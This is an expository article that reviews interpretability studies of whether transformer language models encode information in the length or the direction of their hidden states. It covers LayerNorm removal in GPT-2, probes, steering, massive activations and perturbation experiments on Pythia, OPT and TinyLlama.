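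Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Three of the 10,000 texts caused this high loss because they contained characters or combinations of characters that were missing from the further training, and the model became extremely overconfident after them. Normalisation limits the length of the vector that reaches the output step, which also limits the scores of the tokens. Without it, an unfamiliar input can produce scores of almost any size.

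In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest confidence neurons cut the entropy by more than 3% while changing the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the ablation changed neither, although the neurons still had long output vectors pointing in the ignored directions. In the original GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

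GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident without LayerNorm. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from probably 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of the change in performance. In a copy of GPT-2 Small that still had LayerNorm, ablating the top three confidence neurons lowered the entropy to the level of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

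Removing LayerNorm also eliminated some large differences in length. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token of a text has a far longer hidden state than the others. Its norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. Many attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) concentrate on the first token, and researchers have linked this to its large norm. But removing LayerNorm reduced the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention only from 55% to 45%.

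GPT-2 models can evidently work well when their hidden states have more similar lengths. This counts against the idea that the original models stored much essential information in length. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the further training could have moved that information into the directions of the hidden states, and the experiments cover only the GPT-2 family, released in 2019.

Researchers often estimate an attention head's direct contribution to the scores by treating normalisation as a fixed rescaling. In the original GPT-2 Small, these estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect, because deleting a head's contribution changes the length of the hidden state and therefore the divisor applied to everything else. In the altered model, which has no LayerNorm, the error was zero.

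### The learned scale vectors

The learned vector g in both formulas also changes the sizes of the normalised hidden state's entries, making some larger relative to others. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the scale vector. Its entries are the same for every text once training ends, so it can't encode anything about a particular text.

In Pre-Norm models, the scale vector doesn't add to what the network can compute, because the next step is always multiplication by a matrix, which can absorb it. Suppose the scale vector is (2, 0.1) and a row of the matrix is (3, 5). Together they compute 6x₁ + 0.5x₂ from the normalised entries x₁ and x₂. A matrix row of (6, 0.5) would do the same with no scale vector.

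Training nevertheless works better with scale vectors. They make up only 0.008% of the parameters in a Llama-style model of about a billion. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained a model of 120 million parameters without them, its final loss was 0.028 higher. The difference was still 0.015 after they adjusted the learning rate for that model.

Their explanation is that scale vectors speed up learning. Take a single weight w and its entry g in the scale vector, which together act as one weight a = g·w. If the best value is a*, then under idealised gradient descent a approaches it at the rate

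(g² + w²)(a* − a)

Without the scale vector, the rate would be just a* − a. If training starts at g = 1 and w = 0, g² − w² stays at 1, so the extra factor is 1 + 2w², which rises from 1 to 3 as w goes from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues prove the advantage only for a simplified model with a single linear layer, but the experiments also suggest it.

Scale vectors affect what a model can compute when no matrix follows them directly. Gemma 3, for instance, has extra normalisation layers that rescale the output of each attention module and perceptron before the model adds it to the hidden state. The scale vector in these layers sets the size of the addition, and therefore how far the addition can turn a hidden state of a given length. In such a model, a component can't make its whole addition much longer for one token than for another. It could still combine several vectors of different sizes within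 one addition, because normalisation keeps their ratios.

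## What direction and length each carry in trained language models

Normalisation makes it awkward for a transformer to use length, but one component could still convert length into a direction for the next component to use. To test whether trained models rely on anything like this, researchers have trained probes on length and direction separately, and have changed one during a run while keeping the other fixed.

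### Probes with and without length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva studied seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA for true and false answers, SST-2 and IMDB for positive and negative film reviews, and CivilComments for toxic and harmless comments. For each model and dataset, they trained linear probes on the raw hidden states, the normalised hidden states and the norm alone. The table shows accuracies averaged over the four datasets. Guessing would give about 50%.

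| Model | Raw | Normalised | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |

Removing the length barely changed probe accuracy. Across the 28 combinations of model and collection, accuracy fell in 13, rose in 10 and stayed the same in 5, and it never changed by more than 0.9 percentage points. The raw and normalised probes also gave nearly the same results at each layer.

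The norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%. Only chance would put a probe well below 50%, so differences of about five points are probably noise. These results are strong evidence against a simple norm code for truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity, in which one class of text has longer hidden states than the other. A linear probe on a single number can only set one threshold, so none of the three probes would detect a code in which very short and very long hidden states both meant "toxic", though nothing suggests that such a code exists.

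### The small models compared with the 70B model

If narrow models store more information in length, normalisation should reduce their accuracy more than it does for wide models. The 1B and 3B models have a width of 2048, against 8192 for the 70B model. Normalisation raised average accuracy by 0.1 points in the 1B model, 0.3 in the 3B and 0.1 in the 70B. The small models classified texts less accurately than the large one, but access to the length did not narrow the gap.

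Norm-only accuracy was slightly higher for the small models (52% and 55%) than for the large one (49%). This fits the argument, but much of the difference arises because the 70B model's probes scored below chance on SST-2 (45.2%) and CivilComments (47.1%), presumably through bad luck.

The TruthfulQA result is harder to dismiss because the norm-only probe scored above 50% in all seven models, with about 56% in the 1B and 3B models and 50.5% in the 70B model. Length may carry a little information there, perhaps because true and false answers tend to differ in wording. But including length did not make the 1B model's probe more accurate (73.6% with length, 74.0% without), so length seems to have added no information beyond what direction already provided.

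The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of whether small models encode by scale. First, a width of 2048 is not very narrow. Pythia-1.4B has that width, and any shortage of directions would be worse in the smaller of the two Pythia models. Second, the study included no rare features, which are more likely to be encoded some other way. When the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues ran short of dimensions, they dropped the least important features first. Sentiment and toxicity come up constantly in text, so even a crowded model would probably give them good directions.

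### Why an onion code could pass unnoticed

The agreement between raw and normalised probes says little about onion representations, because normalisation preserves the ratios they depend on.

Suppose a model stored sentiment and toxicity along a single direction, adding 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, then 0.4 for a toxic text and −0.4 for a harmless one. The four combinations give these amounts:

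| Text | Amount |
|---|---|
| Negative, harmless | −1.4 |
| Negative, toxic | −0.6 |
| Positive, harmless | 0.6 |
| Positive, toxic | 1.4 |

A linear probe with a threshold at 0 can classify sentiment perfectly, but no threshold classifies more than three of the four cases correctly for toxicity. If the rest of the hidden state has a constant length much greater than these four amounts, normalisation shrinks them all by about the same factor, so both probes perform as before, while a probe that uses only the norm would detect almost nothing.

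The real probes reached 89% on SST-2 and 78% on CivilComments in the 1B model after normalisation. So, at least for most texts, a probe can read sentiment and toxicity without first subtracting something larger. Other features could still lie along the same directions at smaller magnitudes, but finding them would take something like the onion probe, which Aparin and Gaintseva did not use.

### Changing the length at a fixed angle

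Aparin and Gaintseva also tested how length affects a model's output. They computed a direction for each concept by subtracting the average hidden state of 256 negative examples from that of 256 positive ones. Three quarters of the way through the model, they rotated every token's hidden state until it had a chosen cosine similarity with that direction, and multiplied its length by a chosen factor.

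For example, the hidden state (3, 4) has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the concept direction (1, 0). Raising the cosine to 0.8 without changing the length gives (4, 3). Multiplying that vector by 1.2 gives (4.8, 3.6), which has the same direction.

They measured the effect on the concept, such as the change in the share of positive continuations, in percentage points. They also measured perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so if it doubles, the typical probability of the correct token halves. The table gives averages over the models and collections, with perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's.

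| Chosen cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2 × length | Concept effect, original length | Concept effect, 1.2 × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the extra length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and changed the concept effect by only 1.4 points. The researchers conclude that the angle controls the concept and that the length affects how stable the model stays.

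That factor of 1.8 comes from models that the edit had already badly damaged. Perplexity was 84 times normal even with the longer hidden states. At a cosine of 0.3, where the edit had nearly its full effect on the concept and did much less damage, the extra length hardly mattered. A change of 1.4 points is small in absolute terms but large relative to an effect of 3.5.

Aparin and Gaintseva conjecture, but did not directly test, that the norm, or length, of a token's hidden state partly determines how much information the state can represent. On this view, a strong edit at fixed length takes up capacity that other information needs, and increasing the length restores some of that capacity. Length would then be a resource that all features share, rather than a code in which each length has its own meaning.

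The geometry suggests a more specific explanation. Increasing one part of a vector while keeping its length fixed shrinks the rest, as when the second entry fell from 4 to 3 in the example. If a hidden state starts out perpendicular to the concept's direction, turning it to a cosine of 0.7 with that direction, without changing its length, shrinks the rest to 71% of its original size. Restoring the rest at the same cosine would require making the whole vector 1.4 times its original length.

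Later additions change the direction of a longer hidden state less, so extra length may keep them from swamping the remaining information. It may also limit the damage when later layers respond badly to an unfamiliar input. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations from the capacity conjecture, and neither explanation requires the model to get any information from the length.

Extra length doesn't consistently help smaller models more, although the capacity conjecture might lead us to expect that of narrow models. The paper gives separate perplexities only for the 70B model. At a cosine of 0.7, the extra length cut that model's perplexity by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.8 for the average. At 0.5, the factors were 1.7 and 1.3.

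Direction matters even when the concept's share of the hidden state stays the same. In a further test, the researchers kept the norm and the concept cosine fixed and rotated the rest of the hidden state by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 22% to 23%. The rise was largest when they rotated it towards directions in which hidden states normally vary a lot, where we would expect much of a model's information to be.

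### Changing a predicted month

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tried to change specific predictions by editing direction alone and then length alone. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is", covering every combination of 12 months and 12 intervals. Llama chose the right month in 95% of cases, Mistral in 85% and Qwen in 70%.

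The researchers grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted. In the direction-only intervention, they gave the last token's hidden state the average direction of another month's group and kept its original length. This moved the prediction towards the other month in roughly the last third of the layers. In the length-only intervention, they kept the direction and rescaled the hidden state to the other group's average length. This failed at every layer in all three models.

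This is causal evidence that direction determines the predicted month in the late layers. The evidence against length is weaker, because the length-only intervention may have been very small. The prompts differ only in the month and the interval, and hidden states with similar content often have similar norms. If the average norm was 20.0 for "July" and 20.2 for "August", rescaling by 1% would do nothing even in a model that used length. A fairer test would move the hidden state equally far in the direction and length interventions.

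The early layers are also harder to interpret. Haim and McNamee first edited the tokens for the starting month and the interval by adding the difference between two group averages, which changes both length and direction. These edits worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Direction-only and length-only edits to the same tokens failed everywhere.

The direction-only intervention replaces the token's whole direction with a group average, while the original intervention adds a vector to the token's existing hidden state. Because the two differ in more than length, we can't tell from the direction-only intervention's failure what length contributes, or whether early layers need both direction and length.

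Haim and McNamee suggest that the direction of the final hidden state determines how the tokens are ranked, while its length affects only how confident the prediction is. Their formula leaves out the normalisation layer before the output step. That layer removes the effect of length on confidence too, so the failure in the last layer is unsurprising.

### Length that does not track the prediction

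The same researchers examined hidden states from 1,000 Wikipedia passages of about 15 tokens and another 1,000 of 500 to 600 tokens. For pairs of passages, they compared the hidden states of tokens near the end of each and measured how much the model's predictions after those tokens differed.

Two hidden states can be far apart because they differ in length or in direction. If they point the same way and have norms of 15 and 25, the distance between them is 10. If both have a norm of 20 and they point 29 degrees apart, the distance is also about 10. To separate the two cases, Haim and McNamee correlated the difference in predictions with the distance between the hidden states, and also with the angle alone.

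For tokens that differed between passages, the angle began to correlate in the late layers with the difference in predictions. The distance showed no stable relationship. When every passage ended in the same token, a full stop, both measures were more closely related to the predictions in deeper layers.

Haim and McNamee infer that the norm encodes information specific to the token and its context that does not determine the next token. Their data don't establish that the norm encodes such information. The comparison shows that norms vary between tokens in a way mostly unrelated to the predictions, but it doesn't identify any property of the context that can be read from the norm. Random variation would also weaken the correlation with distance. The evidence is correlational, and the curves are published without numerical values.

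### Longer hidden states during reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) link the length of hidden states to how intensively a model is reasoning. They had models answer the same questions with and without writing out their reasoning, then trained sparse autoencoders at each layer and picked out the features that were more active when the model reasoned.

In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, both the activity of these features and the average norm rose sharply in the last quarter of the layers. The rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.86 in the 1.7B model, 0.85 in the 8B model and 0.88 in the 14B model, so it hardly depended on model size. These correlations are weaker evidence of a direct link than they appear, because hidden states are running sums that tend to grow with depth, and anything else that grows with depth will correlate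 with their norm.

Their comparison of norms with and without written reasoning is more informative because it holds the layer fixed. Norms were higher with reasoning, especially in later layers, but the two kinds of answer also contain different words. In late layers of Qwen3-8B, the tokens with high-norm hidden states included many connecting words such as "if", "then" and "but", which are more common in step-by-step arguments.

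The mathematical explanation that Zhang and colleagues give does not require a norm code. If features have perpendicular vectors of length 1 and strengths zᵢ, then

‖h‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₘ²

Activating more features, or activating them more strongly, makes the hidden state longer. The researchers estimated a component of length 186 for the basic content and another of length 117 for reasoning. The two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.06, so their sum has a length of about 225, which is 21% more than the basic content alone. The reasoning component has its own direction, as in an intensity code, and the extra length is a by-product of adding it.

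They also prove bounds on how well the norm measures the total activity of the reasoning features. The upper bound is roughly √k times the lower one, where k is the number of these features active at a token. If 100 are active, their total activity could vary about tenfold for the same change in norm.

Longer hidden states also tended to come with less certain predictions. In the last quarter of the layers, the rank correlation between the norm and the entropy of the output was between 0.52 and 0.67. This fits GPT-2's confidence neurons, which add length to make predictions less certain. If greater length encoded confidence, the correlation would be negative.

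### Shrinking the longest hidden states

To test cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the longest hidden states by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers while the model was working on a problem. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen hidden states. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when they shrank the hidden states of 1% of the tokens at each of these layers. The Llama models are versions trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

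| Model | No intervention | Longest states shrunk | Random states shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 24.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4% | 70.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.1% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 88.3% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 94.3% | 86.3% | 92.3% |

(The table omits Qwen3-32B because the published control figures for it seem to be in the wrong columns.)

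Shrinking the longest states did more harm in every model. This is causal evidence that the tokens with long hidden states are important, but it doesn't establish that the length itself matters. Important tokens may happen to have long hidden states while their directions hold all the information the model uses. To test this, the experiment would need to damage the same tokens' hidden states in another way, for example by rotating them without changing their length.

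Shrinking a hidden state also makes later additions change its direction more. Adding (0, 2) turns (3, 4) by about 10 degrees but (0.3, 0.4) by about 30, so the harm from shrinking could come entirely from the change in direction.

The extra harm from shrinking the longest states has no consistent relationship with model size across the Qwen3 and Llama families. Among the Qwen3 models, it falls steadily with size, from 46 points in the 1.7B model to 4 points in the 14B model. The 1.7B model also lost 19 points when the researchers shrank random states, so it is more fragile in general, and its larger extra loss may not mean that smaller models rely more on length. Among the Llama models, the extra loss rises with size, from 1 point at 8B to 6 points at 70B. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the extra loss at the same proportion was 3 points for the 8B model and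 18 points for the 70B model.

One of the researchers' methods runs a layer again whenever the norm peaks. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 60% to 70%, but lowered accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 28.8% to 25.2%. Running a layer again changes both the direction and the length of the hidden state, so the AIME gain is evidence that the norm marks useful places to intervene, but it doesn't show what the length itself does.

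### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have the largest norms, usually including the first token in the text. Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced how they arise in Qwen3-4B. The first token's hidden state is about as long as the others until the seventh layer, where it becomes hundreds or even thousands of times longer. They found a similar jump at a single layer in models of other sizes and families.

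The jump in length starts with the normalisation layer before the perceptron. The first token's hidden state is concentrated in entries where that layer's scale vector is large, so it comes out longer than the other tokens' hidden states. The perceptron then amplifies it enormously. The hidden state's direction triggers this growth, since normalisation has already cancelled out its original length.

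After the jump, the first token's hidden state stays nearly constant through the middle layers, because anything those layers add is tiny by comparison and barely changes its direction. That direction is also almost the same for every text, even though Qwen3-4B has no special start token and the first token can be any word.

A hidden state that is the same for every text can't encode what the text is about. Its length marks the token as the first one, so a norm-only probe could easily identify that position. But a probe on normalised hidden states could identify it too, from the fixed direction. The length that massive activations produce therefore adds no information beyond what the direction already provides.

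The fixed direction affects other tokens. Shi and colleagues found that attention sinks, the concentration of many attention heads on the first token, begin in the layer right after the jump. Attention receives a normalised copy of the hidden state, so it responds to the fixed direction and not to the length.

This may help explain the huge perplexities in Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiment. Their method turned every token's hidden state, including the first's, to the same cosine, which could disrupt the attention sinks. Adding a fixed concept vector instead would hardly turn the first token's hidden state, because it is so long. When they used a fixed vector, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference. They didn't test leaving the first token alone, so this explanation is a guess.

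Massive activations also distort averages. Suppose a text has 99 tokens with a norm of 20 and a first token with a norm of 3,000. The mean is about 50, although no token has a norm near 50, and the standard deviation is about six times the mean. The table shows the same effect in Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements, taken three quarters of the way through three of their models. Each figure is the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean.

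| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |

Across generated tokens, the norm varies by almost the same amount in the 1B and 70B models. Across all prompt tokens, it varies more than twice as much in the 1B model, but this does not show that small models make more use of length.

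## What happens when length and direction are disturbed by equal amounts

The length-only edits in the month experiment may have failed because they hardly moved the hidden state. Vardhan and Teja avoided this problem by rescaling or rotating hidden states so that both changes moved the vector the same distance. They ran their experiment on two sizes of Pythia, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of whether smaller transformers rely more on length.

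### Matching the distance

Suppose that rotating a hidden state of norm 20 by 10 degrees does more harm than making it 1% longer. The comparison is unfair because the rotation moves the vector a distance of 3.5, while the rescaling moves it only 0.2.

Multiplying a hidden state h by a factor α moves it a distance of |1 − α| · ‖h‖. Rotating it by an angle θ without changing its norm moves it ‖h‖ · √(2(1 − cos θ)). To make both distances equal to a chosen displacement δ, Vardhan and Teja set

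α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

Suppose a hidden state has a norm of 20 and is displaced by 5. If only its length changes, the scaling factor α is 0.75 or 1.25, so the norm becomes 15 or 25. If only its direction changes, the vector rotates by arccos(0.969), or about 14.4 degrees, and the norm stays at 20.

The researchers disturbed direction by rotating the hidden state towards a random perpendicular direction, and length by choosing at random whether to lengthen or shorten it. They did this to every token at each of layers 8 to 15 in Pythia-410M, and repeated each experiment with five sets of random choices. Norms in these layers are typically 15 to 25, so a displacement of 5 is between a fifth and a third of the norm.

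Shortening works only if the displacement is smaller than the norm. For a hidden state of norm 15, a displacement of 20 makes α negative (−0.33), which reverses the vector's direction. Vardhan and Teja write that all their experiments meet this condition, but their largest displacement, 20, can't meet it with these norms. The first token's norm can be much larger. According to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), it peaks in Pythia-410M at 42.1 times the reference norm. If the reference norm is about 20, a displacement of 5 at that peak turns the first token's hidden state by only a third of a degree.

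The distances also match only at the first disturbed layer. At a displacement of 5, the rotated hidden states were 35.9 away from the undisturbed ones by layer 15, and the rescaled ones were 12.7 away. Eight independent steps of length 5 would typically add up to 5 × √8, or about 14. The rescaling errors therefore grew about as much as expected from repetition alone, while the later layers magnified the rotation errors. By the last layer, the distances were 123.8 for rotation and 38.9 for rescaling. Vardhan and Teja accept that this gap in distance contributes to the difference in loss, but they see it as evidence that the network responds differently to the two kinds of error.

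### Rotation raises the loss, rescaling harms agreement

The researchers measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia, and the undisturbed model's loss was 4.107. They also tested subject-verb agreement on 200 sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests. Each pair has a correct sentence, such as "The dogs run", and an incorrect one, such as "The dogs runs". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The undisturbed model passed on 89.5% of the pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

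| Displacement | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Ratio | Agreement, rescaling | Agreement, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | – | – |

At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling. The ratio falls as the displacement grows, partly because the damage from rotation levels off. A rotation with displacement 10 raised the loss to 11.2, which is higher than the 10.8 that results from giving every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability. This contradicts Vardhan and Teja's suggestion that a model can't do worse than random predictions.

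Rotation with a displacement of 5 multiplied perplexity by about 43. Much of this damage probably comes from repeating the rotation at eight layers, since the errors had grown sevenfold by the last one.

The agreement results show the opposite pattern. At a displacement of 5, rescaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, or about 41 of the 200 pairs, and rotation lowered it by 1.6 points, or about 3 pairs. Vardhan and Teja compare this contrast to a double dissociation in neuropsychology, where one kind of brain damage impairs one ability and another kind impairs a different one. They conclude that direction and length have partly separate roles in the Pythia models.

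Loss depends on the probability of the right token against all the others, while the agreement test depends only on which of two nearly identical sentences scores higher. A disturbance can therefore raise the loss sharply and leave agreement mostly intact. After a rotation with displacement 10, the model predicts ordinary text worse than uniform guessing over the vocabulary, yet it still scores the correct sentence higher in 77% of pairs. This may explain why rotation did so little harm to agreement, but it does not explain why rescaling did so much harm.

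Rescaling can do harm even if the length carries no information, because it changes how far each layer's addition turns the hidden state. Making the hidden state 25% longer has the same effect on its new direction as making the addition 20% smaller. Making it 25% shorter is like making the addition a third larger. Subject-verb agreement may depend on these proportions, though nobody has tested this explanation. Attention has to bring information about the subject to the position before the verb, and that information has to be strong enough to favour "run" over "runs".

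A better test for information in length would set every token's norm to the average for its layer. This would erase any difference in length between tokens while keeping the proportions roughly normal. If agreement still got worse, the model would probably be using those differences in length.

### Part of speech and parse depth

To find out what a hidden state's length (its norm) might encode, Vardhan and Teja trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from six options. The probe on whole hidden states was right 82.3% of the time, the one on directions 81.6%, and the one on norms 29.7%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In a separate set of probes covering seven layers, the norm-only probes scored 19% to 20% at layers 8, 12 and 16, which are in or next to the disturbed region. The norm therefore contains very little information about part of speech where rescaling did damage. Norm-only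 probes for sentiment and toxicity similarly stayed near chance in other models.

The two sets of results differ on how much the length adds to the direction. In the layer-by-layer results, probes on whole hidden states averaged 91.6% and never scored below 87.3%, which is inconsistent with the 82.3% in the other set. Probes on directions averaged 79.9%, so removing the length lowers accuracy by 11.7 points instead of 0.7. That would be a substantial loss, but it could come from the way the probe learns. Dividing a hidden state of width 1024 by its norm leaves entries with a typical size of 0.03, and a probe trained with a penalty on large weights can do worse on such small inputs even if they contain the same information. Rescaling all the directions to a common length of 20 before training the probe would remove this problem.

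Vardhan and Teja also compared the length of each word's hidden state with its parse depth, the number of steps from the word to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The dogs run", "run" is the root, "dogs" is one step away and "The" is two. Deeper words had slightly longer hidden states, with a correlation of 0.142. The correlation fell to 0.126 after rotation and to 0.036 after rescaling. They infer that length encodes a word's place in the sentence, and that rescaling harms agreement by destroying this information.

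A correlation of 0.142 means that parse depth accounts for only 2% of the variation in the norm, which is far too little to locate a word in the tree. The drop after rescaling also doesn't show that the model uses the relationship, because random changes to the norms weaken their correlation with anything. If norms are spread evenly between 15 and 25, eight random steps of 5 should cut the correlation to about a fifth of its original size, and the observed correlation fell to a quarter. A stronger test would give a word the norm typical of a different depth and check whether the model then chose the verb form that this depth would predict.

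### Repairing one part of the computation

Vardhan and Teja next tried to trace how each disturbance causes damage. They ran Pythia-410M undisturbed and saved the outputs of its attention modules, then ran it again with a displacement of 5, replacing the new attention outputs with the saved ones. Without this replacement, rotation had raised the loss by 3.608, from 4.107 to 7.715. With it, the loss was 6.690, which removed 28.4% of the increase. They did the same with the outputs of the LayerNorm layers.

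| Saved outputs | Rotation damage removed | Rescaling damage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention modules | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| LayerNorm layers | 13.7% | 29.9% |

Vardhan and Teja interpret this to mean that errors in direction act mainly through attention and errors in length act partly through LayerNorm. They note that each pathway accounts for only about 30% of the damage.

However, the table doesn't separate two pathways, because the two repairs overlap. In layers 8 to 15, the attention modules and perceptrons both take their inputs from LayerNorm. Given the saved inputs, all the modules in these layers produce the same outputs as in the undisturbed run. The LayerNorm repair therefore repairs the perceptrons and, if both repairs cover the same layers, includes the attention repair.

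It is also odd that the more extensive repair removes less of the rotation damage. A possible reason is that the perceptrons partly correct errors in the hidden state, which they can't do if they receive undisturbed inputs. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, found some evidence of error correction in Pythia and five other model families. When they added random noise at the first layer, the similarity to an undisturbed run fell in early layers but generally recovered later. They did not trace the recovery to perceptrons, so their role remains a guess.

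The LayerNorm repair left 70% of the damage from rescaling in place, even though every module in layers 8 to 15 received undisturbed inputs. The remaining damage must have reached layer 16 through the hidden state itself, where rescaling had made earlier contributions too large or too small relative to later ones. This change in proportions can cause damage even if the model never stored information in the original length.

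The attention result doesn't hold in every model with LayerNorm. In OPT-1.3B, which is from a different family, rotation again raised the loss more than rescaling did, 32.7 times as much at a displacement of 2. But repairing attention removed 34.4% of the rescaling damage and 27.0% of the rotation damage, the reverse of the pattern in Pythia.

### The smaller and larger Pythia models

The ratio of rotation damage to rescaling damage was lower in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-1.4B at every displacement that Vardhan and Teja tried in both models, so the smaller model seems to depend relatively more on length. They suggest that direction becomes relatively more important as models grow, but warn that they tested only two sizes from one family.

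The displacement is an absolute distance, though. If the larger model has longer hidden states, the same displacement disturbs them less, and the ratio is higher for milder disturbances. To show this effect, the last column of the table gives the displacement at which Pythia-410M would have the larger model's ratio, estimated from the Pythia-410M results above.

| Displacement | Ratio, 410M | Ratio, 1.4B | Displacement giving the 1.4B ratio in 410M |
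|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2 | 56.8 | about 0.7 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 24.4 | about 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.0 | about 4.7 |

In each row, the larger model behaves like the smaller one at a displacement 2.1 to 2.7 times smaller. The first row is the least certain because 0.7 is below the smallest displacement tested. If hidden states in the disturbed layers of Pythia-1.4B were longer by the same factor, with norms of about 43 to 55 instead of 20, the difference between the models would disappear.

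Vardhan and Teja give no norms for the 1.4B model, but Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, measured a mean of 77.9 on a million tokens of Wikipedia. That mean includes late layers, where norms tend to be larger, and some hidden states with norms of up to 1,374, so the typical norm in layers 8 to 15 is probably lower, and 43 to 55 is plausible. The greater width would explain only part of the increase, because doubling the width without changing the typical size of an entry multiplies the norm by √2, from 20 to 28.

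Training also affects length. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied the token that attracts the most attention in small transformers. The typical size of that token's entries kept rising when they continued training without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights, and fell when they continued with it. They also point out that length matters during training, even though normalisation largely hides it from the next component. The gradient, which is used to update the weights, gets smaller as the hidden state gets longer. Two models' hidden states can therefore differ in length for reasons unrelated to the information they store.

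*Angular Steering* (2025) reports that even models in the same family can differ in how quickly their norms grow with depth. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen show how fixed distances can mislead in such cases. They added concept vectors to the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With a fixed multiplier, larger models seemed easier to steer, but the added vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the hidden state's, with no clear relation to model size. When they set the vector's length to a fixed share of the hidden state's and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, they found no significant trend, although they couldn't rule out a moderate one. Changing the measure of success also removed the apparent trend, so the distance was only part of the problem.

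The same correction would work for Pythia. If the displacement is a fixed fraction c of each hidden state's norm, the scaling factor α = 1 ± c and the rotation angle θ = arccos(1 − c²/2) do not depend on the norm. At c = 0.25, the length perturbation would make every hidden state in both models 25% longer or shorter, and the direction perturbation would turn it by 14.4 degrees. Vardhan and Teja did not run this version.

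The smaller model's ratio could be lower because rescaling hurts it more or because rotation hurts it less. For Pythia-1.4B the paper gives only the ratios, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The comparison between sizes also leaves out subject-verb agreement, the one test on which rescaling did more harm than rotation.

### The reversal in TinyLlama

In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation did at a displacement of 2. Vardhan and Teja think the likely cause is the type of normalisation. They ruled out instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) because an instruction-tuned version of OPT behaved like the original. But TinyLlama is their only model with RMSNorm, and it also differs from the Pythia models in other ways.

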